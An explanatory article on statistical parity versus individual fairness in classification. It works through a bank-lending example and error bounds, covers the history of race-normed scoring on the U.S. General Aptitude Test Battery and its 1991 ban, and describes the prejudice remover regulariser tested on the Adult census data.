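# Statistical parity and proportional representation in classification, and their conflict with individual fairness

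## What statistical parity and individual fairness each require

Statistical parity and individual fairness are two standards for judging a rule that accepts some people and turns others away, such as a hiring test, a credit score, or a program that picks which advertisement each visitor to a website sees. A rule meets statistical parity when it accepts people from every demographic group at the same rate. It meets individual fairness when it gives people who are alike for the purpose at hand the same decision, or at least the same chance of one. Researchers argued at length over numerical tests of fairness after the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, but had mostly dropped the subject by the end of the 1970s. They returned to it in the 2010s, after lenders, employers and courts had begun to rely on software that learns its rules from past records.

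A rule that meets both statistical parity and individual fairness is sometimes no better than a lottery, even though each standard sounds fair on its own. The example of a bank with 80 loans to give out shows why.

### Rates, gaps and ratios

A classifier is a rule that maps a person's recorded features, such as income or test answers, to a decision or to a probability of each decision. A protected group is a group whose members share an attribute, such as race, sex or age, that is a legally or morally suspect basis for unequal treatment. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Its base rate is the share who have the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict.

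Suppose that 200 people apply for the bank's 80 loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In A, 50 applicants would repay, and in B, 30 would, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the bank can tell exactly who would repay. If it lends to those 80 people, its selection rates are also 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

Two common measures show how far this is from parity. One is the difference between the selection rates, $|s_A - s_B|$, which is 0.2 here. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, call it the demographic parity gap (demographic parity is another name for statistical parity). The other is the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, which is 0.6 here. Exact parity means a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1, but when parity is not exact, the two measures can differ sharply on how close it is. An employer who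 hires 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another has a gap of only 0.01, even though the ratio is 0.5.

Neither formula includes who would repay, so a bank that predicts repayment perfectly can fail, while a bank that picks 40 applicants at random from each group would pass.

Exact parity is the same thing as proportional representation, in which each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the pool. Write $\pi_A$ for A's share of the applicants and $s$ for the selection rate over everybody. Then

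$$\text{A's share of those selected} = \frac{\pi_A \, s_A}{s}.$$

This equals $\pi_A$ exactly when $s_A = s$, so the equality holds for every group exactly when all groups have the selection rate $s$, which is parity. In the example, group A makes up half of the applicants but 50 of the 80 borrowers, or 62.5 per cent. Its share of the 80 borrowers would be half only if each group had 40.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which gave individual fairness its mathematical form, describes the same equivalence in terms of information. Under parity, learning a person's outcome gives an observer no information about which group that person belongs to. The paper also states an approximate version: if the selection rates of two groups differ by at most $\epsilon$, then so do the probabilities that a selected person comes from one group or the other. The approximate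 version does not hold in general. If the two groups in the employer example above are equal in size, their selection rates differ by only 0.01, yet two-thirds of the people hired come from one group. Near-parity in selection rates guarantees near-proportional representation only when the classifier accepts a sizable share of the people it judges.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators work with the ratio. The EEOC (2024), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, draws the line at four-fifths in its guidelines on selecting employees. Federal enforcement agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact when

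$$\frac{s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}}} < 0.8,$$

where $s_{\text{high}}$ is the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. The rule goes back to the 1970s and may not last much longer, since the agency has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (2026).

The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. The agencies may disregard a ratio below 0.8 if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, an employer who hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The agencies may also disregard a low ratio that arises because a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. A ratio above 0.8 can still count against an employer if the difference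 is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. Even when a test has an adverse impact, an employer can keep it by validating it, which roughly means showing that it measures something the job needs.

The rule is based on a legal distinction between disparate impact and disparate treatment. Disparate impact is a much lower selection rate for one group under a policy that is neutral on its face. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of membership in a protected group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits both in employment, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The bank with perfect foresight produces a disparate impact without any disparate treatment because it never asks which group anyone belongs to.

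### Similar people, similar chances

Individual fairness makes no mention of groups. Dwork and colleagues start from a similarity metric $d(x, y)$, a function that states how far apart two people are for the purpose of the decision, with 0 for people who are exactly alike and 1 for people who are as different as can be. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that person $x$ gets the loan. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

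$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

Two applicants at distance 0 must have the same chance. At distance 0.1 their chances may differ by up to ten percentage points. At distance 1 there is no constraint, and the bank may accept one of them for certain and refuse the other for certain. (When there are more than two possible outcomes, the left-hand side becomes half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes, which comes to the same thing for a plain yes or no.)

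The definition uses probabilities because a fixed cut-off can treat nearly identical people very differently. A bank that approves only applicants with credit scores of at least 650 gives an applicant with 650 a probability of 1 and an applicant with 649 a probability of 0. Any sensible metric would put those two very close together, so the cut-off violates the condition. To comply, the bank has to raise the probability of approval gradually with the score and decide partly at random for applicants near the middle, which many people would find odd in a lender.

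A lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies individual fairness under any metric. The fairness condition must therefore be combined with a measure of what the decision-maker loses by a bad decision. A standard optimisation method can then find the classifier that minimises this loss while satisfying the condition.

The hard part is choosing the metric $d$. Dwork and colleagues say it should ideally capture how similar people truly are, but concede that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They want the metric to be public and open to dispute, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. They also point out that rough metrics are already in use, such as lenders' credit scores and colleges' combinations of grades and test results. Some admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged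 groups, which amounts to adjusting the metric.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses a narrower version of the definition that measures similarity on the non-sensitive features alone. This version cannot treat the same exam mark as meaning something different for a student from a worse school if the only sign of the worse school is the student's group.

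Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, argue that individual and group definitions of fairness both have serious problems. Individual definitions guarantee something substantial to each person, but they need either strong assumptions about the data or a metric that society agrees on. Group definitions are easy to check on any data, but they guarantee individuals very little. For example, suppose a society is split evenly between men and women and between two races, blue and green. A classifier that jails all blue men and green women, and no green men or blue women, can have equal rates of wrongful imprisonment for both sexes and for both races, even though an innocent blue man is certain to be jailed. A classifier that accepted people in the same pattern would likewise satisfy statistical parity.

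Dwork and colleagues describe a worse case, which they call the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the bank makes its 80 loans to 40 people in A who would repay and 40 of the 70 people in B who would not. This satisfies parity exactly, but the bank turns down every creditworthy applicant in B, and next year it can cite the defaults as evidence that lending to B loses money. Something milder apparently happens in hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors, who count the interviews, but take less care to invite the best ones.

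### The 80 loans under both standards

An honest bank that wants parity would do far better than that. The cheapest way to go from 50 loans in A and 30 in B to 40 in each is to refuse ten people in A who would repay and accept ten in B who would not. Borrowers then repay 70 of the 80 loans. The bank needs only six such swaps to satisfy the four-fifths rule, which gives 44 loans in A and 36 in B, a ratio of 0.82. Five swaps give 45 and 35, a ratio of 0.78, which is just below the required 0.8.

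The simplest metric for a lender puts two people at distance 0 if both would repay or both would default, and at distance 1 otherwise. Perfect prediction satisfies individual fairness under this metric, but making the ten swaps violates it. The ten people in A whom the bank refuses are, by the metric, identical to the 70 repayers it accepts, yet their loans go to ten people at the maximum distance from them. Drawing lots among the 50 repayers in A is gentler but still violates individual fairness, since each of them would have a 0.8 chance of a loan while every repayer in B has a chance of 1.

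Could some cleverer lottery satisfy both standards? Under this metric all repayers must share one probability, $p$, and all defaulters another, $q$. The selection rates are then

$$s_A = 0.5p + 0.5q, \qquad s_B = 0.3p + 0.7q.$$

Setting the two groups' approval rates equal gives $0.2p = 0.2q$, so $p = q$. Every applicant must then have the same chance of a loan, 80 in 200, and the bank can't use its perfect knowledge of who will repay. On average, 32 of the 80 loans are repaid. The four-fifths rule requires only $q \ge p/3$, and under it the bank does best by giving repayers a two-thirds chance of a loan and defaulters a two-ninths chance.

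| Lending rule | Loans to A and B | Impact ratio | Loans repaid | Error rates in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 50 and 30 | 0.60 | 80 | 0 and 0 |
| Four-fifths rule, by swaps | 44 and 36 | 0.82 | 74 | 0.06 and 0.06 |
| Parity, by swaps | 40 and 40 | 1.00 | 70 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Four-fifths rule, with equal chances for equals | 44.4 and 35.6 | 0.80 | 53.3 | 0.28 and 0.26 |
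| Parity, with equal chances for equals | 40 and 40 | 1.00 | 32 | 0.50 and 0.46 |

The last two rows give averages over many lotteries. The bank misses out on ten good loans under parity alone, and on 48 under parity combined with strict individual fairness.

Whether the two standards conflict depends on the similarity metric. A regulator who believed that people in B had fewer chances to build savings might count the 40 strongest applicants from each group as all similar to one another and different from the rest. Lending to those applicants would then satisfy both standards.

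Real lenders can't foresee who will repay, so they rely on scores, and the conflict arises around the cut-off. Benítez-Peña and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram of people from two groups, with lines joining near neighbours. A single cut-off keeps most neighbours on the same side but accepts the two groups at different rates. Using a separate cut-off for each group evens out the rates but splits pairs of neighbours who differ in little except their group.

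### Why it does not help to leave the group out

Deleting race and sex from a classifier's data does not guarantee parity. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness. In the loan example, the bank with perfect foresight took no account of groups and still had an impact ratio of 0.6 because the base rates differed.

In real data, other features also stand in for the missing one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans, with no record of skin colour, in a place where postcode correlates with racial origin. Surnames and occupations can also act as proxies in American lending, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which separates simple proxies, where one feature reveals the group, from complex ones, where several features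 together reveal it. Complex proxies are hard to spot by eye. Dwork and colleagues point to an informal study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer from his Facebook profile would have hidden very little.

Suppose 90 of the 100 applicants in group A live north of a river, and 10 of the 100 in group B do. A bank that lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south has an impact ratio of 0.11, even though it never asks which group an applicant belongs to. It also violates individual fairness, because two people who are equally likely to repay get different decisions if they live on opposite sides of the river.

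Ignoring group membership can lead to similar people being treated differently, even when nobody is using a proxy. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering while the less talented go into finance, and a majority with the opposite pattern. An employer who wants talent, knows only the majority's pattern and ignores group membership will recruit from finance. Because the employer ignores group membership, it hires the less talented minority students and passes over minority engineers who are as able as the majority financiers it hires. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) makes the general point that group membership sometimes carries useful information, which is lost when a model ignores it.

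Blindness to group membership does guarantee one version of individual fairness. Some researchers compare each person with an imaginary twin who has the same features but belongs to the other group, and require the classifier to give both nearly the same prediction. A classifier that never sees the group automatically passes this test. But the twin keeps the same postcode, surname and friends, so passing is compatible with everything described above.

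The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, object that deleting the proxies as well often discards information that is legitimately relevant to the decision. In the loan example, which is the extreme case, willingness and ability to repay are themselves correlated with group, so a bank that deleted every correlated feature would have to delete what it wants to know.

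### The least error that parity allows

The ten swaps give the bank an error rate of 0.1 in each group. Zhao and Gordon proved that no classifier satisfying parity can achieve a lower sum of the two error rates, however good its data.

Take one group with base rate $b$, selection rate $s$ and error rate $e$, where an error is either a loan to someone who would default or a refusal to someone who would repay. If the bank made no errors, $s$ would equal $b$. Each wrongful loan pushes the number of people selected up by one, and each wrongful refusal pushes it down by one, so the two rates can never be further apart than the error rate:

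$$|b - s| \le e.$$

Parity means that both groups have the same $s$. To get from A's base rate to B's, one can go by way of that common selection rate, and the direct distance is never longer than the detour:

$$|b_A - b_B| \;\le\; |b_A - s| + |s - b_B| \;\le\; e_A + e_B.$$

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.2, and the swaps achieve exactly that sum. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least 0.1, half the difference in base rates.

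If parity is only approximate and the selection rates differ by $g$, the same argument gives $e_A + e_B \ge |b_A - b_B| - g$. With 44 and 36 selected, the gap is 0.08, so the errors must sum to at least 0.12. The swaps again meet the bound exactly, with an error of 0.06 in each group.

How the errors divide between the groups depends on how many loans the bank can make. With 100 loans, it could lend to 50 people in each group, and every error would be a loan to someone in B who cannot repay it. With 60 loans, it would lend to 30 in each, and every error would be a refusal to someone in A who could have repaid. The error rates sum to 0.2 in both cases, but the errors harm different people.

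Zhao and Gordon warn that their bound gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their size, whereas a bank's overall error rate weights them by number of applicants. If B supplied only one applicant in a hundred, the bank could select both groups at A's rate of 0.5, with an error rate of 0 for A and 0.2 for B, and report an overall error rate of 0.002.

A lender that cannot predict outcomes perfectly will normally have an error rate well above this lower bound. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) derives the exact minimum error under parity for any number of groups, including when the data predict outcomes only imperfectly. The minimum comes from solving a transport problem known as the Wasserstein barycentre problem, which is to find the single distribution that all the groups' score distributions can reach with the least total movement. The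 paper also gives a procedure, based on this result, for adjusting a trained model's scores, and proves that it produces the most accurate classifier parity allows when the original scores are the best possible. The minimum applies to classifiers that may randomise their decisions and use the applicant's group.

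## The American job-referral test that ranked applicants within racial groups

In 1981 the U.S. Employment Service began using lookup tables to adjust job applicants' test scores by race to bring about parity. The Service is the branch of the Labor Department that supports the states' public job offices, where job seekers register and employers list vacancies. About 19.2 million people applied through these offices in 1985, according to the Portland Observer's *Racially Based Score Adjustments Deemed Justified for Widely Used Employment Test* (1989). About 8 per cent of them took the General Aptitude Test Battery, a timed test of verbal, numerical, perceptual and motor skills that dates from the 1940s.

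Officials wanted nearly everyone to take the test. They had results for about 500 jobs, and new statistical work had persuaded them that it could predict performance in all 12,000 American occupations. But black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. (On a bell curve, one standard deviation below the average is the 16th percentile.) Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), employers had needed to validate any test with a disparate impact. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), a detailed attack on the practice, Gottfredson writes that officials feared most employers would avoid a test with such unequal results, and so decided to remove the inequality from the scores.

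### From raw score to percentile

The fullest account of the system is a 1989 report by a committee of the National Research Council, edited by Alexandra Wigdor and John Hartigan, a Yale statistician. The Labor Department had commissioned the study in 1987. The report's chapter on referral, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, describes the scoring steps. Each applicant's answers produced five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. Staff looked up each score in a table for the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or "other", which mostly meant white and Asian). The table gave a percentile, the applicant's rank within that group on a scale of 1 to 100.

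The National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program* describes how, when a vacancy arrived, the office searched its files from the highest percentile down and called people in. Employers received the percentile and a general explanation of the method, but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment.

Three published conversions show how much an applicant's racial group affected their ranking. The third comes from Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account by an editor at a Virginia newspaper.

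| Job | Raw score | Percentile if black | Percentile if Hispanic | Percentile if other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-skilled work | 276 | 50 | 32 | 22 | Portland Observer |
| Many skilled jobs | 300 | 79 | 62 | 38 | Gottfredson |
| Bookkeeping | 300 | 83 | 67 | 45 | Reason |

In one job family, a black applicant needed a raw score of 283 to reach the 70th percentile and a white applicant needed 327. A single percentile cut-off therefore meant a different raw-score cut-off for each group.

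This produces parity because a fifth of every group is, by construction, above that group's 80th percentile, and a tenth is above its 90th. If the office works down its list and stops at percentile $c$, it has referred the same share of each group:

$$s_{\text{black}} = s_{\text{Hispanic}} = s_{\text{other}} = 1 - \frac{c}{100}.$$

When applicants are ranked within their own group, the groups' selection rates match however far down the list the office goes. The National Academies committee calculated what would happen under ranking by raw score if the group averages differed by 0.9 standard deviations. An office that referred 20 per cent of majority applicants would refer only 4 per cent of minority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.2.

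In practice, parity was only approximate, because the conversion tables came from people already working in various jobs, not from applicants for the vacancy. The committee called the samples idiosyncratic. It tried the conversion on 72 groups of workers, with the cut-off set to accept half of the nonminority workers in each, and found a median acceptance rate of 55 per cent for minority workers. If an employer also required something like a certain level of education, the score gap among the remaining applicants could narrow, and the standard conversion would then overcorrect for it. Parity applied only to referrals, since employers still chose whom to hire.

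### Why an imperfect test turns away more able minority workers

The National Academies committee first assessed how well the test worked, using 755 studies that compared workers' scores with their supervisors' ratings or their success in training. It put the average correlation at about 0.3, with 90 per cent of jobs between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means the scores are useless as predictors and 1 means they are perfect. The Employment Service's own reports had tended to give 0.5 or more. The committee thought those figures were inflated, partly because they rested on the assumption that every worker in the country was a potential applicant for every job.

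At a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and job performance, a low score is fairly weak evidence that a person will do the job badly. Someone at the 16th percentile on the test still has a 38 per cent chance of being a better-than-average worker, and someone at the 84th has a 62 per cent chance.

The committee also checked whether the test underrated black workers, and reported in the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* that it generally did not. In 72 studies with enough workers of both races, the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was lower for black workers, at 0.12 against 0.19. But a single formula fitted to all workers was more likely to overestimate black workers' ratings than to underestimate them. The ratings may be biased, since supervisors tend to rate workers of their own race higher. However, a review of objective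 measures such as output and accidents found racial differences of about the same size.

So the committee's case for adjusting the scores did not depend on the test being biased. It depended on the test being weak. Let $m$ be the gap between two groups' average scores and $r$ the correlation between score and performance, with both measured in standard deviations. If a given score predicts the same performance in either group, the gap in average performance is only $rm$. With $r = 0.3$ and $m = 1$, a full standard deviation on the test goes with only 0.3 on the job. Now compare a majority worker and a minority worker who do the job equally well. The difference in average performance accounts for $r \times rm$ of the gap in scores, and the rest of the gap remains between them:

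$$m - r^2 m = (1 - r^2)\,m.$$

This comes to 0.91. On average, the score gap between equally good workers from the two groups will be almost as large as the gap between the groups overall. An office that refers people by raw score will turn away far more of the good workers in the lower-scoring group.

The committee illustrated this with 91 white and 45 black carpenters who had taken the test and been rated by their supervisors. With an arbitrary pass mark, 11 of the 71 good white carpenters (15 per cent) and 8 of the 16 good black carpenters (50 per cent) failed. Among the poor carpenters, 45 per cent of the white and 17 per cent of the black ones passed. The committee judged that "the inadequacies of the technology should not fall more heavily" on groups already burdened by discrimination. It recommended that the Service go on adjusting scores, either by using percentiles within groups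 or by adding $(1 - r^2)m$ to each minority applicant's score. At these correlations, the two methods give almost the same result.

### What the adjustment costs

Gottfredson used the same carpenters to argue the opposite. She simulated an adjustment large enough to give good black carpenters about the same chance of passing as good white ones. Six more good black carpenters and twelve more poor ones passed, bringing the number of black carpenters who passed to 31, of whom 17 were poor workers.

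That is a serious drawback, but the carpenters are an extreme case. Supervisors rated 78 per cent of the white carpenters as good but only 36 per cent of the black ones. With base rates that far apart, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.42 under exact parity, however good the test. A correlation of 0.3 and a one-point gap in scores imply a much smaller difference in base rates. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, and 78 per cent of white workers are good, then about 68 per cent of black workers are good too, and the bound falls to 0.10. The last two rows of the table show the errors for this more typical job, assuming that 76 per cent of white applicants pass, as among the carpenters.

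| | White | Black, raw scores | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters: good workers who fail | 15% | 50% | 13% |
| Carpenters: poor workers among those who pass | 13% | 38% | 55% |
| Typical job: good workers who fail | 20% | 56% | 19% |
| Typical job: poor workers among those who pass | 18% | 21% | 27% |

In the typical job, the adjustment achieves nearly everything the committee wanted and raises the share of poor workers among the black applicants who pass by six percentage points. The committee also estimated only a small loss in predictive accuracy. The scores' correlation with performance fell from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if the test overestimates black workers' performance. The committee called this loss trivial for an employer who takes one applicant in three, but not for one with ten or twenty candidates for each opening.

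Gottfredson also cited later research to argue that the committee had underestimated how well the test predicted job performance. By the committee's reasoning, a more predictive test would need a smaller adjustment, but it would still need one. Even if scores had a correlation of 0.5 with performance, the average scores of equally good workers from the two groups would still differ by 75% of the original gap. Within-group percentiles always close the whole gap, so they would overcompensate.

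### Equal scores, unequal ranks

The other objection, which is unrelated to productivity, is that two people who gave equally good answers got different places in the queue because of their race. In the committee's own illustrations of how it would report scores, a black applicant at the 84th percentile of the black table and a white applicant at the 50th percentile of the "other" table each have a 50 per cent chance of being better than average at the job. The office would call the black applicant first. It would treat a black and a white applicant who were both at the 50th percentile of their own tables as equals, although the black applicant's chance was 40 per cent and the white applicant's was 50 per cent.

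If the similarity metric is predicted performance, ranking within groups clearly violates individual fairness. The committee could reply that the metric should be actual performance, in which case ranking by raw score violates it, because good white workers pass far more often than equally good black workers. The committee conceded that no rule for using a test can satisfy both ideas of fairness unless the test is perfect or the groups have the same distribution of scores and performance. This follows from the formula, because $(1 - r^2)m$ is zero only when $r$ is 1 or $m$ is 0.

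Actual performance is hard to use as a metric because the office can't observe it. If a black applicant and another applicant have the same raw score, the test gives the office no reason to think that the black applicant is the better worker. The committee's argument is about how often the office will make a certain mistake across a whole group, and it doesn't help the office decide between these two people.

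The score adjustment also doesn't closely match the problem of false rejection. The committee stressed that false rejection results from low scores, regardless of race. Able white and black applicants with low scores both suffer from it, but only the black applicants get an adjustment. Gottfredson added that the adjustment mostly helps minority applicants with fairly high scores, because offices refer applicants from the highest score down. She also said the committee's calculations gave no weight to the higher-scoring white and Asian applicants who lost their places. She seems right that the choice between the two ideas of fairness was moral and political, although the committee had said its case rested on "scientific grounds". Her criticism does not refute the finding that the errors fall unequally.

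The committee looked for a way to keep higher scorers from losing referrals. Under its Combined Rules plan, an office would refer everyone who qualified by either raw score or percentile within their group. In the committee's example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four people. Ranking by raw score would refer three white applicants and one black applicant, ranking by percentile would refer one white and three black applicants, and the combined list would have three of each. Nobody loses a referral, but six people rather than four compete for the two jobs, so the white applicants' chances of being hired may still fall.

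### The challenge and the ban

The Justice Department had objected before the study began. In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, wrote to the Employment Service that the law allowed racial preferences "only as a last resort", to remedy persistent and egregious discrimination by the particular employer. The Service was applying them regardless of whether an employer had ever discriminated. The Justice and Labor Departments agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until the committee reported.

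According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law read the cases differently. It pointed out that an appeals court had approved adding 250 points to every minority candidate's score on a promotion exam in New York's prison service. But the court relied on evidence that the exam underrated minority candidates, and the aptitude test generally did not. The National Research Council's committee left the legal question open, but noted that the Service might not be able to rely on the rulings that let employers adopt affirmative action voluntarily, because the Service was not the employer.

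Secrecy made the practice harder to defend. Larry Holman, a laid-off shipping supervisor, took the test in Virginia in December 1989, and a company shelved his application because of his percentiles. According to Reason, the handout with the test told him that a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49 per cent of test-takers nationwide, and didn't mention race. The committee itself had called it deceptive to give applicants these percentiles without explaining that each group had its own table. In the summer of 1990 someone inside the government gave the conversion tables to a newspaper in Richmond. On 10 July Elizabeth Dole, the labor secretary, suspended the whole test for two years, although the dispute was about the scoring. The Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* (1991) reported that the official aims were to improve the test's predictions and make it legally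 sound.

Congress was then debating a new civil rights bill. According to Gottfredson, the committee's definition of fairness had entered the legislative history of the 1990 version, which President Bush vetoed, and judges might have read it as requiring employers to adjust scores. When this became public, the sponsors of the 1991 version, who were already denying that it was a quota bill, accepted a ban on such adjustments. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). The ban covers referral as well as hiring. It rules out both the Service's tables and the committee's preferred adjustments, and probably the Combined Rules plan too, since a place on that plan's second list depends on an adjusted score. Computer scientists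 later proposed much the same adjustment for whole data sets.

After the ban, employers were still liable for disparate impact, under law that has kept changing since. Some psychologists turned to banding, in which an employer treats scores as tied when they are too close for the test to separate reliably. On the Wonderlic, a common employment test, such a band can be 0.96 standard deviations wide, almost as wide as the average gap of 0.97 between black and white test-takers. Even so, Gottfredson found that only one form of banding removes most of the disparate impact. In that form, the employer picks minority applicants first within the band and moves the band down each time the top scorer is picked.

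## The prejudice remover and the census income data

The Employment Service equalised its referrals after applicants had taken the test. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) proposed bringing parity in earlier, while a classifier is still learning. The method adds a penalty, known as a regulariser, to the training objective to discourage statistical dependence between the model's decisions and a protected attribute such as sex. The paper calls this penalty the prejudice remover, and researchers still measure new methods against it.

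Kamishima and colleagues tested the prejudice remover on the Adult data, a familiar test case in the field. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the data consist of 48,842 records from the 1994 American census database, with 14 features such as age, education and occupation. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The University of Toronto's documentation, *The Adult dataset*, lists 32,561 records for training and 16,281 for testing. Kamishima and colleagues used only the test records.

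About two-thirds of those records describe men. About 30 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women have high incomes, so the base rates differ by 0.19. Researchers treat a prediction of high income as the favourable decision, as if a lender were relying on it, although the people in the data aren't applying for anything. Only 24 per cent of people have high incomes, so a program that predicts a low income for everyone is correct about 76 per cent of the time.

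### Three causes of unfairness

Kamishima and colleagues trace unfairness in classifiers to prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy. They define prejudice as statistical dependence on the protected attribute, whether or not anyone intended it. Prejudice is direct if the model uses the attribute itself. It is indirect if the decisions vary with the attribute, for example through a proxy such as address. It is latent if other features depend on the attribute but the decisions do not. The penalty targets only indirect prejudice, and a classifier without it satisfies statistical parity.

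Because of underestimation, a model trained on limited data can be less fair than the data. High-earning women make up less than 4 per cent of the Adult records, and learning algorithms tend to smooth out rare patterns. Calders and Verwer had earlier used these records to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats features as independent within each class. The gap between men and women grew from 0.19 in the data to 0.34 in the predictions, and removing sex from the features reduced it only to 0.28. Ordinary logistic regression on the same records does better, with a gap of 0.189, almost the same as in the data.

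Negative legacy is unfairness already in the records. A bank that used to refuse minority applicants without assessing them has few records of them, and a bank that refused people who deserved loans has the wrong labels for them. Kamishima and colleagues thought this was hard to detect or correct without other information, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases. Their penalty pushes predictions towards parity whether a difference in recorded base rates is real or comes from negative legacy.

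### The prejudice index

The prejudice index measures indirect prejudice as the mutual information between the decision and the attribute, which is the amount that learning one of them reveals about the other. Write $\pi_g$ for group $g$'s share of the pool, $s_g$ for its selection rate and $s$ for the selection rate over everybody. For a yes-or-no decision the index is

$$\text{PI} = \sum_g \pi_g \left[ s_g \ln\frac{s_g}{s} + (1-s_g)\ln\frac{1-s_g}{1-s} \right].$$

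Under parity every $s_g$ equals $s$, each logarithm is $\ln 1 = 0$, and the index is zero. Otherwise it is positive.

Suppose a classifier selects men and women at the rates at which they have high incomes, 0.30 and 0.11. The overall rate is then 0.237. The bracket comes to 0.0105 for men and 0.0524 for women, and so

$$\text{PI} = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.0105) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.0524) \approx 0.024.$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An observer who doesn't know a person's sex has 0.547 nats of uncertainty about the decision, and learning the person's sex removes 4 to 5 per cent of it. That sounds negligible even though the impact ratio is 0.37, so the index is hard to interpret on its own. Kamishima and colleagues also report a normalised version, which divides the index by the geometric mean of the uncertainty about the decision and the uncertainty about the attribute. It runs from 0 to 1 and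 is 0.041 here.

### The training objective

The penalty works with any model that outputs probabilities. Kamishima and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training means finding the weights $\Theta$ that minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}(D;\Theta) + \eta\, R(D,\Theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2.$$

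Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood, which adds up, over all records $D$, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's true class. It is zero for a perfect model and negative for any other, so $-\mathcal{L}$ measures inaccuracy. The last term keeps the weights small, a standard guard against overfitting. The middle term is the prejudice remover, and $\eta$ sets its strength.

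To compute the penalty, one needs each group's selection rate under the current weights. The exact calculation would run over every possible combination of features, which is far too slow. Kamishima and colleagues replace it with plain averages of the model's probabilities $p_i$ over the people in the data:

$$\hat{s}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} p_i, \qquad \hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i.$$

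Here $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ and $n$ the number in the whole data set. Putting these averages into the index and multiplying by $n$ gives $R$. It changes smoothly with the weights, so a standard optimiser can work out which way to adjust them. In an earlier attempt, the same researchers used the probability for the average man and the average woman instead. This was a poor approximation because the logistic curve bends, so the probability for a group's average member generally differs from the group's average probability.

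A classifier that reproduced the Adult records perfectly would have no inaccuracy but a penalty of about $0.0245\,\eta$ per record. A classifier that gave everyone the same 24 per cent chance would have no penalty but an inaccuracy of 0.547 per record. Leaving aside the small-weights term, the uninformative classifier has the lower total loss once $\eta$ exceeds about 22.

### What happened on the Adult data

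Kamishima and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the records, testing on the remaining fifth, and averaging the results after each fifth had been the test set once. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is derived from their gap and normalised index, which determine both selection rates given that two-thirds of the people are men.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Men and women called high-income (approx.) |
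|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.851 | 0.189 | 26% and 7% |
| Same, with sex deleted | 0.850 | 0.184 | 26% and 7% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 19% and 5% |
| Penalty weight 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 6% and 1% |
| Penalty weight 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 1% and almost none |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.813 | −0.002 | nearly equal |
| Calling everyone low-income | 0.76 | 0 | none |

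At a weight of 30 the classifier almost closes the gap, but it does so by selecting almost nobody, and its accuracy is less than a percentage point above that of a program that ignores its data. The impact ratio does not improve. It starts at about 0.26, hardly changes at a weight of 5, and then falls. By the four-fifths rule, the heavily penalised classifiers are worse than the one with no penalty.

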